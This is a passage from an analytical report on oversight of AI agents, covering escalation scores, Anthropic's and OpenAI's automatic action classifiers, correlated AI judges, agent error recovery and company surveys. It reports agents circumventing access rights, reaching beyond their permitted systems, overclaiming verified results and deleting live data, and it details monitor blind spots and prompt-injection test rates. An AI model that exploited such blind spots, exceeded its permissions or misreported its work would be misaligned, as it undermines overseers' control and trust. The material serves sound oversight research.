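In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a separate score for content moderation by language models, which decide whether posts break rules on subjects such as hate and violence. Most of the researchers work for the company Zefr. Their score combines the probability the model assigned to its answer, its stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or an unclear policy. The flags also help direct the work, since a senior reviewer can handle missing evidence but an unclear policy needs rewriting.

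A review in this study cost about 64 percent as much as a missed error. Under the escalation rule, a post is therefore worth reviewing only if it has more than about a 64 percent chance of being wrong, which makes review much harder to justify than in the invoice example.

Bachar and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o-mini on text posts, the cost was $127 without escalation and $38 with escalation based on their score. The best simple rule based on the model's probabilities cost $132. But the paper's cost formula adds a cost for each missed error and subtracts the cost of each caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. At the stated prices, the 148 reviews alone would have cost about $80, more than the reported total of $38.

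The published accuracy figures make it possible to redo the calculation. The table assumes that reviewers catch every error that reaches them.

| Method | Posts escalated | Errors among them | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 |
| Best simple rule | 331 | 117 | 33 | $207 |
| Trained score | 148 | 105 | 45 | $118 |

The trained score still costs the least, but it saves 7 percent instead of 70. The simple rule costs far more than doing nothing because only about a third of the posts it escalated were wrong. By the same calculation, the trained score produced a net saving with only two of the seven models tested on text and none of the nine tested on short videos.

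These results depend on the high cost of review. At the invoice company's prices, the 45 errors that the trained score missed would cost $9,000, so the company would do better to review all 900 or so posts for $3,600.

### Automatic checks on a coding agent's actions

Whether a command is acceptable depends on what the user wanted, unlike an extracted date, which is either right or wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's programming agent handles this. The agent's automatic check is the same one as in the experiment with testers.

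The check lets some actions through without examining them, including edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can normally reverse, and actions that only read information. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

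The classifier first gives a quick answer that leans toward blocking. If that answer is to block, the classifier examines the action again with more reasoning. Among 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. If ten in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the second check would avoid about 810 needless blocks and let through roughly one more dangerous action.

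The 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

More than 20 default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown sources or bypass review on shared systems. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must return control to the user, or the program stops if no user is present.

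Companies can add limits that do not depend on the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that forbid an action or require approval apply before the classifier runs. These rules matter more now that the automatic check is the usual starting mode on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

Tests by outsiders gave very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with invented cases. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81 percent in another test, on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. A company therefore can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own work.

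OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, routine actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, while requests to control other applications on the computer still go to the user. The sandbox is an upfront control that leaves the reviewing agent with fewer decisions to make.

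Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to attack both products with instructions hidden in content the agents would read. No attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with the automatic check on, and only 0.09 percent succeeded with it off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time without the check and 6 percent with it, which better shows how much a check can help a more vulnerable agent. OpenAI has since updated its check.

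### Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

The gain from adding a second or third AI checker depends on whether the checkers fail on different cases, as the earlier arithmetic on shared misses showed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones, a figure that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites.

Kohli, who works at Apple, used nine models from seven developers. They judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

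*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

On the main set of 1,000 questions, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6 independent votes.

The nine-judge panel's majority answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Judges of the same quality who made their errors independently would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, so a company should not treat unanimous approval as proof.

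Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people often disagreed about them too. Kohli accounted for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed, but disagreement explained only about 7 percent of the shortfall on the main set.

Tests on questions with clearer answers also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 91 percent.

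Buying a better checker from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A second model can still be useful as a warning, because when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. In the OCBC study, using both models' readings raised the share of fields approved on real invoices from 21 to 28 percent. But the company can't assume an answer is correct just because the models agree.

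### Whether agents repair their own mistakes

If checks fail to stop an error, the agent might still notice and fix it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested this with 129 errors that agents had made during simulated tasks, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line. They restored each task to the point just after the error and let 12 models continue from there. A full recovery meant correcting the error, causing no other damage and finishing the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, the agent also had to tell the customer about the error.

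The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16 percent of its attempts without help and 27 percent with repair instructions. The average for all models was 2 percent without help and 5 percent with instructions. Most models did no better when told that an error had occurred, or even which action had caused it.

Some of the errors counted in these rates may have been impossible to fix. Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the errors could be fixed and proved that 15 could not. On the fixable errors in two of the three test environments, the best model recovered 54 percent of the time when given instructions. Most models also had to continue another model's work, which may be harder than correcting their own.

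It is more worrying for a company that a run can complete its task and still leave damage behind. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the test for task success had left the original error in place, and some of those errors were duplicate payments. A manager who counted completed tasks would have recorded all 40 runs as successes.

Agents may be better at finding errors when that is their only job. In the project behind *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents first reported that they had verified mathematical bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by agents found that their checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and eventually verified 203. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many errors the audits missed, but it suggests having a separate agent look for errors instead of relying on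 the first one to notice them.

### Errors that the score does not flag

A score can only detect the kinds of problems it measures. OCBC's score estimates whether a model has read a document correctly. If a fraudster sends a well-made fake invoice with a new bank account in the usual place, the model may read it perfectly, and the score will probably be high. The company would need a different check, such as comparing the account with its supplier records.

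A good score can also become unreliable when the cases change. The error limit in the OCBC study holds only if new documents resemble the ones Jin and colleagues used to set the cutoff. They expect a document with an unfamiliar layout to get a low score and go to a person, which is a safe outcome. A document is more dangerous if its layout is familiar but its contents have changed meaning. When the supplier in COSO's example switched from monthly to quarterly billing, its invoices could have looked the same as before.

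None of these tests followed a score in live use for months, so they can't show how quickly it gets worse. The company will not learn this from escalated cases either, because the errors that matter are among the cases approved because of their score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes that experts check a random sample of what AI reviewers have accepted, and repeat this whenever the models change. Jin and colleagues also plan to keep their score up to date using routine checks of approved documents.

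For the company with 1,000 invoices, such a sample would be cheap. Suppose a change among its suppliers raises the error rate in the 700 approved invoices from 0.5 to 3 percent, which would cost an extra $3,500 a month. Checking 50 of the approved invoices costs $200 and has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one error. One error would be weak evidence of a change, since the chance of finding at least one is 22 percent even at the old rate. Two or more would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of finding that many is 44 percent after the change and 3 percent before it.

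## Interviews and surveys: which controls companies use

Experiments can measure how many errors a reviewer or an automatic check stops, but not how many companies use either. The most detailed evidence on which controls companies use comes from interviews with engineers who run agents. Surveys of executives cover far more companies, but their questions are vaguer, and most of their sponsors sell advice on AI.

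### Twenty teams and 86 deployed agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots, between April and November 2025. They also ran an online survey that received 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in full or pilot use. The researchers work at universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and their funders include several companies that sell agents, such as Google and Amazon.

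In the survey, 68 percent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent for fewer than five. People helped evaluate the output of 74 percent of the agents. Among the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of live use and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different users different versions of an agent.

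The survey figures are imprecise because every question was optional and some drew few answers. The question about steps got 60 answers, and the one about evaluation got only 31. Of those 31 respondents, 74 percent reported using human evaluation, but even if they were a random sample, the true share could be between about 57 and 86 percent. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52 percent chose AI judges and 42 percent chose fixed rules. The paper's abstract describes the 74 percent as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but their answers show only that people took part in the evaluation.

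"Intervention" is also a loose term, because a user who reads the agent's answer and types the next request has arguably intervened without approving anything.

The interviews are more informative about what people do. One team's agent diagnoses failures in software services. It can read data from the live systems and write a bug report, but it cannot change anything, and an engineer decides what to do about the report. A wrong report can still mislead the engineer, but it does no damage until someone acts on it. The team also put a layer of software between the agent and the company's tools that hides the tools' internal workings from the agent.

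Another team's agent assists with software development and recommends actions, which engineers carry out themselves. This is a strong form of expert sign-off because a recommendation has no effect until an engineer acts on it. Clicking a button to approve an action is a weaker form, and the experiments with permission prompts show that people can do it with little attention.

An AI agent that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment has more freedom. It always follows the same sequence, but it completes each step alone: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. A second model then scores the result, and experts review the low-scoring cases and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample matters because the other feedback arrives late, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

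Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moves old code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a sandbox, and the new code goes live only after passing automated checks. Code suits this arrangement unusually well because software can compile and test it within minutes, whereas no comparable test can establish that a treatment was medically necessary.

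### People replaced test sets but not limits

These teams used human judgement in place of only one upfront control, testing against known answers. They still kept tight limits on what the agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 gave their agent a predefined sequence of tasks, six made it read-only and three confined it to a sandbox or simulation. In the survey, 52 percent of agents mainly served employees, which limits the damage from errors and means colleagues are nearby to correct them.

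The limits also gave reviewers less to check. An engineer who receives a bug report from a read-only agent has only the report to judge. If the agent could also restart servers and edit settings, the engineer would have to reconstruct everything it had done, and some of it might be impossible to reverse. So the success of human review at these companies is poor evidence that it would work at a company without such limits.

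Much of the testing is missing because test sets take a lot of work to build. Regulated fields have little public data to test on, and Pan and colleagues describe teams that spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team adapts its agent to each client's tools and local language, so one test set could not cover all its clients. Of the five teams that built test sets, four assembled them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. An accounts department could probably start with the least work in the same way.

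Part of the human evaluation was upfront testing, though without a fixed set of tasks. Domain experts helped developers check the agents' answers during development. The 74 percent figure therefore does not support releasing first and reviewing later.

Most of these teams also had time to wait for a reviewer. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said that even an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times as fast as a colleague. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no real-time requirement, and seven of those already had people reviewing the work at a relaxed pace. The exceptions included two teams with voice agents, since a reviewer can't approve each sentence of a phone call before the agent says it.

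The limits sometimes failed. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent could get around them when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

It is harder to establish whether the limits caused these agents to succeed, because the researchers recruited through their professional networks and studied agents that had reached users, so they had no failed projects for comparison. Research prototypes in the wider survey ran for many more steps without a person intervening. Pan and colleagues infer from this that teams restrict agents more as they approach release, but they did not follow any agent from prototype to release. The cautious projects may also have been the ones that got released.

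Only 39 percent of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or manual work. The rest could not know whether an agent with human review did better than manual work, and a company needs to know that before it decides how much review to pay for.

The study is also becoming dated. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Current models can work alone for far longer, so ten steps may no longer be a typical limit. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates". The teams' reasons, such as the cost of test sets and the difficulty of checking real-world results, will probably stay relevant longer than the percentages.

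### EY's survey of 1,754 leaders

EY, a professional services firm that audits companies and advises them on AI, published its first *Trust in Agentic AI* survey (2026) on December 3. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,606 top executives and 148 senior government officials in 25 countries between July 17 and August 19, 2026, according to a Japanese trade report, GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026). All had some responsibility for AI at an organization that uses agents and has annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million.

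EY reports that agents could make or approve material business decisions, such as hiring or procurement, at 41 percent of these organizations. Only 21 percent let agents start financial transactions, and 19 percent let them conclude contracts. Evidently, even companies that give agents broad authority often withhold the power to move money, the same kind of permission limit that the interviewed engineers described.

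EY's most quoted figure is that 6 percent of surveyed companies have monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all of their agents. The shares were much higher on other questions in the same survey.

| Control that respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Can stop an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% |
| People able to spot problems and step in check most or all agents | 62% |
| Real-time oversight of most or all agents | 52% |
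| Constant monitoring of most or all agents, with exportable logs | 26% |
| People able to spot problems and step in check every agent consistently | 23% |
| Monitoring and logs, plus detection of runaway behaviour before it does harm | 11% |
| All of these, plus a set procedure to stop and reverse wrong actions | 6% |

A company can truthfully report that people oversee most of its agents even if it has no log of what those agents did, so it could be counted in a headline about widespread oversight or in one about a lack of oversight.

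The 6 percent figure may also understate how prepared companies are, because it includes only those with all three capabilities across most or all of their agents. A bank with excellent controls on its three payment agents but none on its 20 agents that summarise documents would not qualify. The share of companies with these controls on the agents that can do serious damage would be more useful for deciding whether later detection is adequate, but it is missing from the survey.

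A more worrying finding is that 44% of respondents could stop an agent but had no way to detect runaway behaviour before it did harm. Knight Capital had the opposite weakness. Its staff saw the losses building within minutes but had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. In the earlier example, sampling takes 4.5 days to find a payment fault, and an instant off switch would prevent no losses during that time.

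Executives may not know which controls their own companies have. Forty-six percent of chief executives believed their organization could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67 percent of other top executives. The two groups mostly answered for different companies, but such a large gap suggests that the answer depends partly on who responds. In an earlier survey, EY (2025) asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, 12 percent answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11 percent.

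Ninety-nine percent of the organizations surveyed had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that needed intervention or repair. The survey did not measure severity, and a near miss could be a control working as intended. Another question provides better evidence of errors that got past controls. Of the 1,204 respondents who reported a wrong action by an agent, 37 percent said at least one such action had taken effect and needed correction. That is about 445 organizations, or a quarter of the whole sample.

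Seventeen of 92 telecommunications organizations had all three capabilities, as did 15 of 137 in banking and capital markets, but none of the 93 in healthcare did. EY points out that telecommunications companies and banks already run operations centres around the clock and face rules on recovering from outages. They may have extended controls they had built for other systems to cover agents, which would cost less than building new ones.

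### Whether controls stop errors

Organizations with all three capabilities had problems and near misses as often as the others. But among organizations that had seen wrong actions, 77 percent of those with all three had stopped every wrong action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the rest. The two results are plausible together because these controls act on an agent's errors but don't make the agent more accurate.

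Part of the difference follows from how the group was defined. To qualify, an organization had to report that it could detect runaway behaviour before it did harm. The outcome being compared is whether it had stopped wrong actions before they took effect. An organization that answered yes to the first question would be inclined to answer yes to the second.

The figures also don't measure the share of wrong actions that controls stop. An organization with a 90 percent chance of stopping each wrong action has an 81 percent chance of stopping all of them if there are two, but only a 59 percent chance if there are five (0.9⁵). Two organizations with equally good controls can therefore give different answers because one runs more agents.

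On the other hand, the survey may understate the benefit of monitoring. Organizations without it will miss some errors that took effect and report that they stopped everything, so their true figure could be well below 62 percent. Monitoring also reveals more problems, so organizations that report the same number of problems may not have had the same number.

### Whether controls bring savings

EY's headline links connected controls to greater savings. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), the headline is based on 64 percent of respondents with the controls naming time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39 percent of the others. These figures reflect how respondents ranked benefits, not how much money they saved. A company that saved $5 million but gained more from new products could leave savings off its list,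 while one that saved $50,000 and gained nothing else could rank savings first.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points, even though only 105 organizations had all the controls. But the gap could have arisen even if the controls saved no money. Suppose that, regardless of their controls, 80 percent of companies experienced with agents and 30 percent of newcomers name savings as a leading benefit. The gap would appear if 68 percent of the companies with the controls and 18 percent of the others were experienced. Experienced companies would then be about eight times as likely as newcomers to have the controls. A link that strong is conceivable, since a company is unlikely to build a recovery procedure for most of its agents in its first month of using them.

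EY acknowledges that the causation could also run the other way. An agent that performs well saves money, and its managers give it more authority. Because that adds risk, they then pay for monitoring and recovery, partly out of the savings.

Organizations with all the controls were about twice as likely to let agents start financial transactions (39 percent compared with 20) and prepare regulatory filings (41 percent compared with 20). They were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54 percent compared with 33). These results are consistent with some companies using later detection and recovery to drop approvals and save staff time.

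EY questioned each organization only once, so the answers cannot show which came first. A better test would compare an agent's costs before and after the company added monitoring, using similar agents that did not yet have it as a control group. EY's sample is also unweighted, and all the answers are self-reported.

EY had found a similar association a year earlier. In IT Brief Asia's *Responsible AI governance drives business gains but risk gaps persist* (2025), companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were 34 percent more likely to report better revenue growth. This second correlation adds little evidence that the controls cause growth, since successful companies can afford committees. EY advises companies on AI, so it benefits when they believe that controls pay for themselves. But it also published the warning about cause and effect, and the less marketable finding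 that companies with the controls had problems just as often.

### A 19-point fall in one month

The news site VentureBeat surveys its readers and panel members about AI roughly once a month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this share fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The survey's question and samples allow explanations other than the one the headline suggests, that a fifth of companies lost trust in their agents within a month.

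The 56 percent combines current practice with plans. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32 percent already let some low-risk agents or changes go live based on automated tests alone, and another 24 percent were building systems to allow it within a year. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent. A company that postponed its plans by six months would have moved from one group to the other without changing its current practice.

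VentureBeat also did not question the same people twice. Each month's respondents chose to take part, and 140 did so in August. The share who make the final decision on AI purchases rose from 44 to 53 percent, which VentureBeat mentions as a possible complication. In July, however, those buyers were more favourable to unreviewed changes than other respondents, at 88 percent. If each group had kept its July views, the larger share of buyers would have raised the overall figure to about 77 percent, so it explains none of the fall.

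The two samples may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month, but it is unlikely that more than a quarter of large companies adopted the same tool in four weeks. Both this rise and the decline in trust may largely reflect who answered the survey. VentureBeat contrasts the two changes, as if companies had bought more tests while relying on them less.

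A result from August alone is more useful. Of the respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61 percent said that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is good evidence that testing does not remove the need for later detection. It does not show that testing is useless, because the survey did not count the failures that tests prevented, and a company that releases 50 features is more likely to have at least one failure than one that releases two.

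### Bypassed reviews and unread output

Some companies have upfront controls but skip them when they are in a hurry. In September, EY (2026) published a separate American survey of 202 senior decision-makers at public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47 percent of respondents knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

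Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, lists further results from the same survey. Ninety-eight percent had a formal AI policy, but 26 percent could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems, so any such agents would escape human review. Formal assurance reviews found problems at 92 percent of the organizations that used them, and the findings changed deployment decisions. This is the most direct support in these surveys for checking before release. But assurance is one of EY's main businesses, and Neely's summary does not indicate how serious the problems were or whether later monitoring would have caught them.

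*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a larger survey, in which the research company Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Between 54 and 59 percent, depending on the type of AI, said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval. The article quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy that appears to have sponsored the survey.

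Those two answers cover very different arrangements. An agent that pays existing suppliers up to $500 acts within set rules, and so does one that can make any purchase the rules don't forbid. The question also covered predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which follows fixed scripts to copy data between programs. Companies have run such scripts without approval for years.

Vanson Bourne also found that 45 percent of respondents believed people in their organization used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Many managers who rely on human review therefore doubt that it takes place. Nobody observed the employees, so unchecked use could be more or less common than respondents believed, but their belief is consistent with the experiments in which reviewers approved work they had barely read.

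Eighty-seven percent of the same respondents said AI projects needed quicker authorization, and 91 percent of that group also wanted approval, monitoring and control to work better. A company can do both if it concentrates on the few projects that can do lasting damage instead of reviewing every project equally. Otherwise, faster approval will probably be less careful.

Deloitte, which like EY sells advice on AI controls, reported that 21 percent of companies had a mature governance model for agents. The survey covered 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Deloitte's definition of maturity includes clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring and audit trails. It resembles EY's definition but adds an upfront limit and leaves out recovery. Respondents also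 judged their own maturity. The difference between Deloitte's 21 percent and EY's 6 percent therefore doesn't show that controls have got worse.

The reported share of companies using agents depends on the survey's wording. The advisory firm KPMG found that 62 percent of large enterprises deploy them (Blake, 2026, *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*). In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their companies were "scaling" agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). A company with one agent in one department could count as deploying but not as scaling. It could also monitor that agent closely and report complete coverage, which would be much harder for a company with hundreds of agents.

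### Where engineers and executives disagree

The engineers describe agents that stop often for people, while many executives describe systems that run without them.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor or funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 60 builders of deployed agents | 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | Universities, with gifts from technology companies |
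| EY, worldwide | 1,754 executives and officials | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions | Sells audits and AI advice |
| EY, United States | 202 AI decision-makers | 85% of agent users have some systems working without real-time human involvement | Sells audits and AI advice |
| Plumb | VentureBeat readers at companies with agents | 32% let some changes go live without human review | News site |
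| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | 54–59% have AI that acts without routine review or approval | Apparently Avanade, which sells AI projects |

Much of this conflict arises because Pan and colleagues counted agents, while the company surveys mostly counted organizations with at least one agent of a certain kind. If each agent had a 10 percent chance of running without human involvement, a company with 20 agents would have an 88 percent chance of having at least one that did (1 − 0.9²⁰). So 85 percent of companies could report unattended systems even if nine in ten agents had a person watching. Real agents in one company are not independent, since the same managers set the rules for all of them, but the example shows that both results can be right.

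Timing may account for some of the rest. The interviews ended in November 2025, and EY's worldwide survey began in July 2026, after several generations of more capable models had been released. Companies may have loosened their limits in between, but none of these surveys followed the same companies across that period, so the size of any change is unknown.

Respondents also differed in what they knew. An engineer who built an agent knows which tools it can call, while an executive responsible for hundreds of agents may know only what the policy requires. Policy is an unreliable guide to what happens in practice, since 47 percent of EY's American respondents were aware of bypassed governance. Engineers' answers have a different bias, because a team that agrees to an interview about its agent is probably proud of how it runs. Usage logs avoid both problems because they record what agents and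 reviewers did.

The interviews and EY's survey still differ on how well limits on agents work. The interviewed teams treated read-only access and sandboxes as their main protection, but 33 percent of EY's worldwide respondents reported that an agent had accessed, or tried to access, data, tools or systems beyond its intended range. EY included blocked attempts, so in some of these cases the limit worked. The others resemble what happened at the interviewed team whose agent got around its user's access rights. Some companies evidently set permission limits that their agents' tools do not enforce.

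The engineers and the executives agree that reliability is a major obstacle. Thirty-eight percent of the engineers who ranked their difficulties put technical performance (which includes reliability) first, and only 3 percent put governance first. In EY's worldwide survey, 55 percent of respondents named reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment. Both groups keep people involved because they cannot yet establish by testing alone that an agent will do the work correctly. The engineers responded by giving their agents less to do between checks. The most common response among the executives' organizations was the ability to switch an agent off, but many of these organizations had no reliable way to tell when an agent should be switched off.

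## Usage and productivity data: what review costs and returns

Companies that sell agents keep logs of whether users approved a request, stopped the agent or let it run. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic and mainly cover programming. Evidence on time and money comes from a wider range of sources, but few of them count the errors that got past review.

### Approvals and interruptions

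Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops, typically after about 45 seconds.

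Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, and instead watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but Anthropic published the auto-approval and interruption rates separately, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted more. Some sessions may have run with no approvals and nobody watching.

Experience may also explain only part of the change. The program asked for approval by default, and some new users may not have known they could turn these requests off. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

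Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users interrupted 9 percent of turns. If their reasons were split the same way, they supplied context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns (0.09 × 0.32). The logs do not record how many turns needed either.

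Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file) made by agents that other companies run on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, which is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, where approving every step takes longer.

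Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, although Waghmare and Sufi classified 115 of 536 tools as irreversible. Agents evidently use such tools rarely, at least in software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the calls. The share is probably higher at a company that uses an agent to pay invoices. If the agent makes nine lookups and one payment per invoice, a tenth of its actions are hard to reverse.

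### What a 97 percent approval rate means

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is much better evidence.

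Users' settings also show how little they want to review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned the checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Without an automatic check, many users would therefore realistically have no check.

Users rejected the agent's plans far more often, 39 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that people most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, which may help explain the difference. But reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out.

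### What prompts cost in time

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the previous default. That does not make the work nine times faster. If a user answers 60 prompts an hour and each takes five seconds, removing them all saves five minutes an hour.

Prompts delay work far more when nobody is there to answer them. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. An unanswered prompt at 10:05 would have stopped the work for the night. Vorwerck's examples are customer stories that Anthropic published to promote the feature, so the results they show may not be typical.

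The company behind Cursor, another programming agent, has published similar figures. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that Cursor's automatic check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent can often find a safer route by itself, and about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. The other 93 percent are a kind of straight-through rate, but Gomes and McPeak don't give a matching error rate.

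They contrast the 7 percent with the roughly 40 percent of actions that were previously blocked at some business customers. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions at a few selected companies.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under its automatic check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the automatic ones.

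Users chose which mode to work in, so this was not a randomised experiment. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when a session touches production systems, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

Such a difference could produce the whole gap. Suppose that, in both modes, 12 percent of flagged sessions on production systems and 1 percent of other flagged sessions contain serious harm. If 48 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 13 percent of the flagged automatic ones involved production systems, the results would match the published figures even if the automatic check prevented nothing.

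The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, there would be 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under the automatic check. The automatic check would have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

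Other differences could hide part of the check's benefit. Automatic sessions probably run longer and contain more actions, so each session has more chances to go wrong. The harm per action could therefore differ by more than the harm per session.

On August 14, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing harm across all sessions in both groups, before and after that date, would be a better test because it would remove much of the effect of users' own choices. Randomly assigning the default to accounts would be better still.

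### How review time limits the gain

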